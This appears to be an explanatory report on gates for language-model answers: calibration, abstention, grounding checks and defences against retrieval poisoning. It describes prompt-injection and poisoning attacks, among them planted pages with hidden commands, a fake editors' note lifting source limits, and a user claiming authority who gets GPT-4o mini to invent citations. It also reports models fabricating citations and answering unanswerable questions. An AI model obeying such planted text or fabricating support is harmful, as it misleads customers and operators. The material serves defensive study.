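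The attacker may not need an unusual question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Their conformal method produced a set of plausible options for each question, with a threshold chosen so that the set would contain the correct option 90% of the time. They then asked the same questions with an invented conversation in the prompt, in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. The sets contained the correct option only 74% of the time. The added text had changed the models' confidence, so the threshold calibrated without it no longer achieved the 90% rate.

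Hu and Su also combined the four models into a single predictor and looked at questions on which it had fairly low confidence but whose sets normally included the correct option. On these questions, the rate fell by more than the average, from 87% to 47%. An attacker who didn't know the answers could still find similar questions by putting them to the system beforehand and noting its confidence. When the attacker targeted only the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence, the rate on those questions fell from 92% to 52%. The overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator who monitored nothing else could easily miss the larger drop.

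Hu and Su then tested a gate published by Wang and colleagues, which acts alone when the set contains one option and calls a human when it contains more. When the invented conversation had turned the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the gate released the attacker's answer without calling a human 12% of the time. The rate was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, although it had been the most confident before the attack. A stricter setting, designed to include the correct option 95% of the time, reduced the combined predictor's rate to 2%, but it also reduced the share of questions under attack on which the gate acted alone from 9.2% to 2.6%.

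One partial remedy is to include attacks in the calibration set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies neural networks whose inputs an attacker has altered, and finds that calibrating on such inputs can make the guarantee more robust. The remedy works to the extent that new attacks resemble those in the calibration set, and an attacker who knows about those has a reason to try something else.

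### How well models abstain

Confidence thresholds would matter less if models reliably abstained on their own. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

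Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical set that omitted necessary facts. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with counterparts without that training, and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. A carefully written system prompt helped, but not enough to make abstention reliable.

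Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in that study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, ran the benchmark on more recent open models and found the same weakness. After standard reasoning training, a 14-billion-parameter model was right in 92.8% of the cases where it abstained, but it abstained on only 45.2% of the questions that called for it. The training had raised that share from 38.7% to 45.2% when the prompt did not mention abstaining, but lowered it from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt did. Li and colleagues improved the combined abstention score by 5.6 points by first training the model to judge which of two lines of reasoning was more trustworthy.

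A model could abstain poorly because it has no useful confidence signal, or because it has one and fails to act on it. Kumaran and colleagues separated these possibilities in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. First the models had to choose an answer, which measured their confidence before they could abstain. Then they saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

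GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. Although nobody had given it a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%.

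In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy among the answers also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%, which shows that raising a model's confidence makes it answer more often without adding to its knowledge. The results are good evidence that the confidence signal drives the decision to answer or abstain, at least in that model.

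In the last phase, the prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold between 0 and 100%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equalled the threshold. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to do either at a threshold of about 46%. In the fitted rule, this threshold equals 1.80 times the model's confidence, minus 97.6, with both in percent. At 100% confidence it is only about 82%, so with an instructed threshold of 90%, the model would abstain more often than it answered even when fully confident.

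The multiplier should be 1, but it ranged from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o, with DeepSeek closest at 1.05. Under the original wording, Gemma barely abstained until the threshold reached 80%, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. The same instructed threshold therefore affects different models differently, and its effect on a single model can change with the wording. A gate that compares the confidence with the threshold in ordinary code avoids this problem, though the confidence still depends on the text the model is given.

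## How does a gate check that the evidence supports an answer?

The shop's assistant can assign high confidence to a figure that appears nowhere in the manual, so a gate can check the retrieved passages instead of relying on confidence. Before the model writes an answer, the gate can check whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. Afterwards, it can check whether each statement in the draft follows from a passage. The early check can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it can't catch an answer that misrepresents good passages.

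### Do the passages suffice?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), working largely at Google, defined the early check in *Sufficient Context*. A question and a set of passages have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. Plausible means that it could answer the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory may fail the test. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, which a gate doesn't have for live questions.

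The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to supply missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. The passages would be sufficient if they also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. An ambiguous question can pass if the passages answer each interpretation. A question about the return period would therefore pass if the manual gave separate periods for ordinary goods and sale items, and the gate would need another check to determine whether to ask the customer which applies.

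To automate the check, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-passage pairs by hand and compared several models' judgments with the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with 93% of them, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. A gate may not need such a large model. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) found that small, specially trained classifiers were nearly as accurate as GPT-4o and orders of magnitude faster.

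Some check of this kind seems necessary, because models abstain less often when they are given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. But blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context would also block many correct ones, since the leading models in the study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Some of those correct answers came from training and others were guesses. A shop might still want to block answers that lack sufficient context, because even a correct guess about its returns policy has no support in the manual.

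Dorval's doctrine does not specify how to weigh a confidence score against a check of the evidence. Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several inputs into one probability, to predict wrong answers from the model's confidence and a yes-or-no label for whether the evidence was sufficient. The gate applies its threshold to this probability. This raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On one hard set of questions, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero, so the label had no effect on the prediction.

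For this combined gate, they used a smaller rater that could not read long inputs, so they cut the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole set if any one chunk sufficed. In the shop's case, the manual's 30 days and the web page's 90 could fall in different chunks. Each chunk would suffice by itself, and the rater would miss the contradiction because it would never compare the two.

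### Does each claim follow from a passage?

Suppose the assistant drafts, "You have 30 days to return this. You need the receipt. We pay the postage." The manual supports the first two sentences and doesn't mention postage. A typical check after generation has five steps:

1. **Split the draft into claims.** RAGAS, an open-source toolkit, breaks an answer into "atomic statements", as *GSAR* (2026) describes. This draft has three.
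2. **Match each claim to passages.** The method in *Deepchecks* (2026) retrieves the passages most relevant to each statement, so the postage claim might bring up the manual's section on delivery.
3. **Score entailment.** A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. A model scores each pair, perhaps 0.97 for the 30 days, 0.95 for the receipt and 0.06 for the postage.
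4. **Combine the scores.** The mean here is 0.66. RAGAS instead reports the fraction of statements that the passages support, which is two out of three.
5. **Compare the result with a threshold.** At 0.7 the gate withholds the draft.

The fourth step matters because averaging can let a false claim through. If the draft had nine supported claims scoring 0.96 each and the same false one about postage, the mean would be 0.87 and the gate would release it. Using the lowest score instead would stop the false claim in both drafts, but a single misjudged claim could then block a good answer. *GSAR* criticises earlier methods for another reason: they give every supported claim equal weight, whatever kind of evidence supports it.

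Splitting can also produce claims that nobody can check. "It doesn't apply to sale items" means little without the sentence before it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) assembled claims from 14 public test sets and discarded about 42% of the examples because a language model classified them as too vague to verify from the claim's wording alone.

Matching words or numbers is a poor substitute for scoring entailment, though it would be simpler. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models enter when they call a tool, such as a date or an account name, and found that 51.1% of the made-up values appeared somewhere in the conversation. The shop could have the same problem with a draft that gives 14 days for ordinary goods, because 14 appears in the manual under sale items. Code that compares the draft's number with the manual's has to identify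 which number in the manual answers the question.

A citation doesn't prove that the evidence supports an answer either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval systems on 3,000 questions. Excluding questions designed to expose gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Google's Gemini gave 70. CustomGPT.ai cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages attached. A gate that required only a citation would have released nearly all of these wrong answers.

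### A threshold that customers can set

Amazon sells a check of this kind as part of Bedrock, its cloud service for building applications on language models. According to Amazon's documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives each response two scores. The grounding score measures whether the response agrees with the source and adds nothing to it, and the relevance score measures whether it answers the question. The customer sets a threshold for each score between 0 and 0.99; a threshold of 1 isn't allowed because it would block everything. If both thresholds are 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either measure, or only reports the failure if the customer prefers.

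In one of the documentation's examples, a bank's source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. The answer "The transaction charges associated with the credit card is 23.99%" is relevant but ungrounded, because the number in the source is for a different charge.

The service's older Classic tier applies "adds nothing" more strictly than the newer Standard tier. It lowers the score for anything not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the Standard tier when this blocks too many valid responses. The same response can score differently in the two tiers, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses of the Standard tier, and advises elsewhere that a financial application may need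 a high threshold. The documentation gives no error rate at any setting, so a threshold of 0.7 should not be taken to mean that 70% of released answers are right.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on software from the company FlowX, shows how a customer could choose a threshold from data. It used 15,090 labelled responses to find the threshold that best separated faithful from unfaithful answers, then applied that threshold unchanged to 2,700 others. A shop could do the same with its own questions, on a smaller scale.

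Bedrock does not apply its other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, to text that the developer tags only as a grounding source. A web page with a hidden command would therefore skip the prompt-attack filter unless the developer also tagged the page for checking. If the application streams its reply to the customer as the model writes it, Bedrock may mark the reply as irrelevant only after the customer has received all of it. An application that needs a gate has to hold the text back until the check finishes.

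### How accurate the checkers are

Researchers usually test checkers on claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. LLM-AggreFact, a common collection, combines eleven datasets of such claims. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the collection's leaderboard averages a checker's balanced accuracy across the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

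*HalluGuard* (2025) reports average balanced accuracies of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for this task, 75.9% for GPT-4o and 75.7% for the checker the paper introduces. If a checker with 77% balanced accuracy were equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, and 50 of every 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would catch about 38 of the unsupported claims and release about 12. It would also reject about 218 of the 950 supported claims. Unsupported claims would make up about 1.5% of those released, down from 5% without the checker, but only about 15% of those rejected.

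Some of the measured error comes from flaws in the test data. Seo and colleagues compared 13 checkers, none of which they had built, and found that 9.1% of their 1,749 examples were ambiguous and 6.7% had wrong labels. They scored the checkers by macro F1, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally but is not comparable with balanced accuracy. Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the labels raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.0 to 86.0, OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4 and MiniCheck from 73.4 to 81.2. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the nine models in that comparison, and it was weakest on claims that required several steps of reasoning. The corrected scores may still be too high or too low for some models, because people inspected only examples where at least one of four other models had disagreed with the label.

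The best choice of checker is still unclear, even with newer models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a small verifier, Jev, with the frontier model Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their averages were 0.6 points apart, but their scores differed on all eleven datasets. On questions put to experts, Jev scored 60.5 and Astra 46.1, while on news summaries Jev scored 48.7 and Astra 68.8. Each dataset had only about 45 claims, so these gaps are uncertain, and the paper warns against quoting any of them alone. They are still a good reason for a shop to test a checker on its own manual instead of relying on a leaderboard.

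The shop should also be careful about using a checker to decide which of two assistants is more accurate. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that checkers misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems. The paper tested claims against single documents, whereas a shop's answer may combine several passages.

### Paper Pilot's citation gate

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) designed a support gate for scientific writing and tested part of it under attack. In the full design, a human author called the manuscript owner must approve the work at eight gates, from the paper's scope, literature and methods to its evidence, claims and final release. Before the owner approves a section, a language model extracts each substantive claim and labels it as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. The model then links the claim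 to a citation, a data file or other evidence, and a claim with no link fails. The model's labels are only advice to the owner.

The experiments used a shorter version with no human approval, consisting of five rules in the system prompt. Three rules told the model to cite only papers that the user had supplied, never to invent a citation, and to insert a marked placeholder wherever those papers did not cover a topic. The other two set the citation format and told the model that a draft with an outside citation fails. No software outside the model enforced these rules, so Shkolnikov's objection to rules in the prompt applies.

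In the main test, each model had to write a literature review on six topics using four real papers. The papers did not cover two of the topics, but the request required a citation for each. Jha and colleagues ran three such scenarios repeatedly, with and without the rules, producing 90 drafts. Ordinary code extracted each citation and checked it against the public record.

Without the rules, GPT-5.2 made up 34 of its 135 citations, or 25.2%. In most of these, it attached invented authors or dates to real identifiers. GPT-4o mini invented none, but it covered all 60 of its unsupported topics in confident prose with no citation. Neither model pointed out that evidence was missing. With the rules, the two models produced 168 citations, none of them fabricated, and marked 88 of the 90 unsupported topics with placeholders.

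Jha and colleagues then attacked the version with the rules in two ways. In one, the supplied literature contained a note, presented as coming from the editors, that the restriction on sources had been lifted. In the other, the user replied to the finished draft by claiming an editor's authority and demanding real citations in place of the placeholders. They counted an invented or outside citation as a breach if the topic should have kept its placeholder.

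| Model | No attack | Instruction in the evidence | User claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 36 (0–10%) | 0 of 36 (0–10%) | 26 of 36, or 72% (56–84%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 24 (0–14%) | 0 of 24 (0–14%) | 2 of 24, or 8% (2–26%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The 60 topics without a breach are limited evidence of protection against indirect injection because they came from only 30 drafts, with two topics each. A model that obeyed the note would probably have done so for both topics in a draft. Applied to drafts, the 3/n rule for zero failures gives an upper bound of about 10% on the breach rate. Also, nobody revised the attacks after seeing them fail. Jha and colleagues call these results preliminary.

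The note in the literature also claimed authority, so the experiment doesn't show that claims of authority work while hidden instructions fail. The attacks differed in both who delivered the claim and when it arrived, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The difference between the models is easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini complied and invented four citations, while GPT-5.2 usually refused and asked the user to send a paper for each missing topic.

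The code that scored the drafts would have made a stronger gate than the prompt. Placed between the model and the reader, it could have blocked every citation outside the approved list, whatever the model had read in the user's messages or the literature. It also detected GPT-4o mini's uncited prose by checking how each draft handled the two unsupported topics, but only because the researchers had planted those topics. A gate in ordinary use would have no list of unsupported topics to check. The code also did not check whether a genuine, approved paper supported the sentence that cited it.

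### Scoring the 90-day answer

Suppose the shop's retriever returns both the manual and the planted web page. The gate scores each draft against each text, keeps the higher score and releases anything that reaches 0.7. With invented but realistic scores, the results might be:

| Draft | Manual | Planted page | Gate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | 0.97 | 0.02 | Releases |
| "You have about a month" | 0.78 | 0.03 | Releases |
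| "You have 60 days" | 0.03 | 0.02 | Withholds |
| "You have 90 days" | 0.02 | 0.98 | Releases |

The gate blocks the 60-day answer, which the model made up, but releases the 90-day answer because the planted page fully supports it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would make the results worse, because the gate would then withhold the answer "about a month" and still release the 90-day answer. Bedrock's check evaluates all the grounding sources together, and the documentation does not specify how a contradiction between them affects the score.

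Checking the passages first might not help either. Joren and colleagues deliberately define sufficient context so that it can contain a wrong answer, because a gate has no access to the right one. If the retriever found only the planted page, the context would count as sufficient. If it also found the manual, a rater that compared the two might detect the contradiction.

The same gate does better against a command typed by the customer. If a customer orders the assistant to say 90 days and no retrieved passage mentions that figure, the draft scores close to zero, provided the developer has kept the customer's message out of the evidence. The effect of a command hidden in a retrieved passage is harder to predict. An entailment model may score "Tell customers they have 90 days" as support because it contains the claim, even though it is an order and not evidence about the policy.

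Support is agreement between an answer and a text. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a grounded answer can be wrong if its source is wrong, and that a correct answer can be ungrounded. An answer that repeated a misprint in the shop's manual would score high for the same reason as one that repeated the planted page. The score also doesn't measure whether the shop has accepted the text as a source for its policy. Requiring several passages to agree would add a further check, but they could all be wrong. If the gate scored drafts against the manual alone, it would give "You have 90 days" a score of 0.02 and block it. To do this, the shop would have to decide that only the manual counts and be able to tell which passages came from it.

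## What happens when the evidence is fabricated or planted?

Support scores can't catch an error in the passage itself. False evidence can also make a model answer when it should decline, before there is a draft to score. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days.

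### Forecasts that nobody can make

Each of 12 language models played an analyst with a client. The prompt gave the date, offered a web search that could return nothing about future events, and listed three options: answer with a probability, search, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal used 40 cases, and the price rose in half of them. All the cases came after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the outcome. The amount of evidence in the prompt varied:

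| What the model saw | Share of decisions to answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The indicators are statistics that traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. They look authoritative but are almost useless for predicting a price ten days ahead. The last row shows that the models did reject a panel that plainly belonged to something else.

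To check whether the models had misread the panels, Aggarwal ran similar tests on cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and rainfall, and added questions that the panels did answer, such as whether a displayed indicator was above 42.6. Without these controls, a model that declined everything would look perfect. The models declined none of the 864 answerable questions, and of the 859 they answered, they got one wrong. At the fullest level of evidence, they answered about 42% of the unanswerable questions. The rainfall questions are weak evidence because their panels included a real forecast, which has some value even ten days ahead.

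Aggarwal counts any answer, however cautious, as a commitment. With the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions were forecasts at least 15 percentage points away from 50%. Most of the rise to 54.0% therefore came from models giving near-even forecasts instead of declining, though the client still receives a forecast that the model had no grounds to make.

### Real panels and invented ones

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal gave 12 models panels for 24 other events. The models answered 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false.

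The paper gives 24.5% as the comparison rate with no panel, but that prompt still showed a price, its seven-day change and two indicators, so it contained a short panel. This explains why the rate is so much higher than the 6.5% for a bare question, and it means the rates from the two experiments shouldn't be compared directly.

The difference in rates between the real and wholly invented panels was 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher. Aggarwal treats rates within five points of each other as equivalent, but acknowledges choosing that margin after seeing the estimate. The invented panels were internally consistent, so the models couldn't detect the substitution, and one would expect similar rates from any reader who can't look up the true prices. The result still matters for a gate because it means a model's willingness to answer is no evidence that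 its sources are genuine.

The amount of evidence had a clearer effect. In another test, on cryptocurrency questions, seven models answered 0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

These averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models account for most of the effect in the fabrication experiment. Together they answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether it was real or entirely invented. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered at least 88% of the time in every version. Both Grok models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-plus never answered, though three-quarters of Qwen3.7-plus's output was unreadable and Aggarwal counted that as not answering. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B rose from zero to between 4% and 17%.

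The pattern also changed with the questions. With real panels in this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% of the time. At the fullest level in the tests on cryptocurrency, sports and rain, Haiku never answered, while Opus answered 86.1% of the time.

### Belief and the decision to answer

The share of answers rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, but the average stated probability moved only from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%. Aggarwal concludes that the evidence changed what the models did much more than what they believed. This conclusion is less well supported than it seems, because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The averages therefore cover only about 30 answers to the bare question and 257 answers with the full panel, and exclude the beliefs of every model that declined.

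A second test separates judgment from action more directly. Aggarwal told the models to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they classified it as unknowable 90% of the time and then answered fewer than 1% of those questions. The instruction reduced the overall answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could evidently make the judgment, but usually did not apply it unless the prompt required them to.

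A gate outside the model could use the stated probability even when the model doesn't act on it. If the gate withheld every forecast within 15 points of 50%, it would release 7.5% of the decisions instead of 54.0%. But the forecasts it released would not deserve much trust. Across all the answers, the price rose only 35.3% of the time when the models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%. This reversal may be specific to those 40 cases, because the models tended to follow recent price movements and agreed with one another 90% of the time.

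### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 540 invented cases about dice, coins, timers and similar subjects. Some unanswerable cases included an irrelevant panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel settled the question, so that the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel. He calls the result a gate, although it is part of the model itself.

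On the original 40 cases, the trained model never chose to answer at any level of evidence. With so few cases, its true rate of answering could be as high as 8.8%. It sometimes asked for a web search instead of declining. This avoided giving the client a baseless forecast, but the search could not have found the answer.

The training worked only when the answer format left room for reasoning. The model always wrote some reasoning in formats that allowed it, but the main trained version wrote none in its 288 responses to a format that asked only for a decision and a probability. Across the 11 trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8% in that format. Versions trained on all 540 cases still rarely answered the unanswerable questions. But after Aggarwal removed 24 sports cases from the training set, one run answered all 48 cryptocurrency and rainfall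 questions at the fullest level of evidence, with a probability each time. The formats came with different sets of questions, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of format and subject. The result is still a warning to developers, who often ask a model for short structured replies because other software can read them easily.

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Most comparisons use 24 to 40 cases. The study collected one response per model in each condition and tested the training on only one small model. Aggarwal has published the models' outputs, so other researchers can at least check the counts.

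### One planted page among ten

A planted fact gives a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, unlike Aggarwal's questions, which had no answer to find. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker writes a document that the retriever will select for a particular question and that states the answer the attacker wants. The attacker only needs to be able to add the document to the collection, which for a web search means publishing a page, and doesn't need access to the model.

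A single malicious document can be enough to make a model give an attacker's answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with one malicious document placed among ten retrieved ones. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer to between 24% and 65% of the questions, depending on the model, dataset and type of attack.

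The application normally puts all ten passages into one prompt, where a hidden command in one can affect how the model treats the other nine. It can instead ask the model the question separately for each passage and use ordinary code to count the answers. Each passage then affects only one of the ten answers, whether it contains a command, a planted fact or an honest mistake.

This separation doesn't help against direct injection. The customer's message goes into all ten prompts, so a command in it could change every vote and produce a unanimous wrong answer.

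### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a wool jumper can go in the tumble dryer. The retriever finds ten web pages, and the model answers from each page separately. It answers "no" from seven pages and "yes" from two, and abstains on the last because that page doesn't mention drying. The gate has to determine whether "no" would also have won if nobody had interfered with the pages.

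Call the votes for the leading answer a, the votes for the runner-up b, and the number of passages that an attacker could have replaced r. In the worst case, all r replacements voted for the leading answer, and all the honest passages they displaced would have voted for the runner-up. Undoing the attack would take r votes from the first answer and give r to the second. The leading answer would still have won if

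a − r > b + r, or a − b > 2r.

The lead therefore has to exceed twice the number of passages the attacker could have replaced, because each replacement can change the lead by two. Here the lead is 5:

| Passages replaced | Honest votes for "no", at least | Honest votes for "yes", at most | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Releases "no" |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Releases "no" |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Withholds |

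A lead of exactly 4 would not protect against two replacements, since the honest vote could have been a tie. Even if all ten passages agreed, the rule could tolerate only four replacements. Abstentions lower the limit further. If six passages didn't mention drying and the other four all gave "no", the rule could tolerate only one replacement.

If r is high enough and the program counts the votes correctly, the rule guarantees that the attacker did not change the winner, but not that the winner is true. The operator also has to choose r without knowing how many passages an attacker controls, and can't work out that number from the votes.

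### RobustRAG

The idea of separating the passages and then combining the answers comes from RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a simple vote. The researchers prove that r malicious votes can't overturn the leading answer if it is ahead by more than r votes among the passages the attacker has not touched.

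A researcher who starts with clean data knows which passages are untouched, but a working gate has only the final votes to go on. Up to r of the votes for the leading answer may be malicious, so that answer's guaranteed lead among the untouched passages is only a − b − r. Requiring this figure to exceed r gives the same rule as before.

Free-form answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in several ways. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each isolated answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords alone. Another version adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token given each passage separately, so no single passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

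Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, which is the share of questions that the system will answer correctly whatever the attacker writes in a given number of passages. For one malicious passage in ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. They also tried real attacks. On one set of current-affairs questions, the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B had these results:

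| Measure | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy with a hidden command | 5% | 72% |
| Accuracy with a planted fact | 16% | 72% |
| Certified accuracy | none | 38% |

Accuracy under the worst possible attack would be between 38%, the certified figure, and 72%, since the two attacks in the test may not be the strongest. A gate that released only certified answers would withhold nearly half of the answers that RobustRAG gets right when there is no attack.

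*SilentRetrieval* (2026), which proposes a new attack, found a smaller benefit from a similar defence. Voting on isolated answers reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defences at the retrieval stage reduced the rate to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long. The program treated two answers as the same if their numerical representations were similar enough. This test might count "30 days" and "90 days" as the same answer, because the sentences differ by only one number.

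### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the information that RobustRAG discards. A language model answers the question from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one whose passages the search engine ranked higher. The language model then writes the final answer from the complete passages in that set.

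This helps most with longer answers. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack and 77.9 with a hidden command in the top-ranked passage. RobustRAG scored 61.2 and 60.4. Another language model assigned the scores.

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages, but it depends on how accurate the contradiction checker is. With eight honest passages out of ten, the theorem requires the checker to find a false contradiction in fewer than one in 16 honest pairs. The theorem also assumes a large number of passages, so it gives no definite probability for ten, and Shen and colleagues rely on experiments for such small numbers.

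RAGSentinel, a system by Quan and colleagues, feeds the question to a small separate model, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes that model's internal activity. It uses these changes, rather than separate answers, to find and discard documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every malicious document if fewer than half are malicious and the malicious ones differ enough from the rest. An operator can't check the second condition on a live question, because that would require knowing which documents are malicious.

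They also ran RobustRAG for comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy measured when there was no attack and attack success measured with one planted document in ten:

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy / attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy / attack success | MS-MARCO: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 38% | 76% / 51% | 86% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% / 6% | 55% / 23% | 79% / 6% |
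| RAGSentinel | 71% / 3% | 61% / 6% | 72% / 5% |

With only 100 questions per dataset, a gap between 3% and 6% is too small to rank the two defences. The HotpotQA results are more informative. RobustRAG does badly there, probably because it reads each passage alone and the questions usually require facts from more than one. Both defences also lose accuracy when there is no attack, and RAGSentinel loses 14 points on MS-MARCO.

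RAGSentinel fails as malicious documents approach a majority. In tests with Mistral-7B, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one once about four of the ten documents were malicious. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, and found that attack success rose only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. But those attackers could not query the separate model, whereas a real attacker might, because the default one is publicly available. They leave attackers with that access as an open problem.

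*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines passages in small groups, represents each group as a point in space, and chooses the centre of the smallest ball that covers a majority of the points. It reports attack success rates as low as 1%. Its certificate limits how far an attack can move the chosen meaning, but not how often the final answer is wrong. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) intervenes earlier, when the retriever selects the passages.

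### Copies and single sources

Seven votes for an answer may all come from one source. If a magazine wrongly states that wool is safe in the dryer and six websites repeat it, the vote could be 7 to 2 for the mistake. An attacker could get the same result by publishing seven pages under different names. Removing identical pages would not catch paraphrases. Quan and colleagues point out that attackers can write documents that support one another, which defeats a defence based on agreement.

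Correct information can also be in the minority because it is new. If a manufacturer changes its washing instructions, the old version may remain on dozens of websites for years. The gate would then release the outdated answer with high confidence, even with no attacker involved.

The search engine's ranking might help, but researchers disagree about whether to trust it. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings and dates because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues argue that a defence should use rankings because search companies have spent more than two decades making them hard to manipulate.

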